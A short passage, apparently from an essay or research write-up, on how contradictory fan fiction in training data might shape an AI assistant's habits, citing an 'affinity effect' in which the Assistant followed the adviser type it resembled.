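Fan stories also contradict one another, but the affinity effect gives some reason to doubt that their effects cancel out. When the training stories contained two types of adviser with different habits, the Assistant mostly followed the type it resembled instead of settling halfway between them. If fan fiction works the same way, a thousand stories about a helpful Draco and a thousand about a murderous one could leave the Assistant with more of the helpful Draco's habits.
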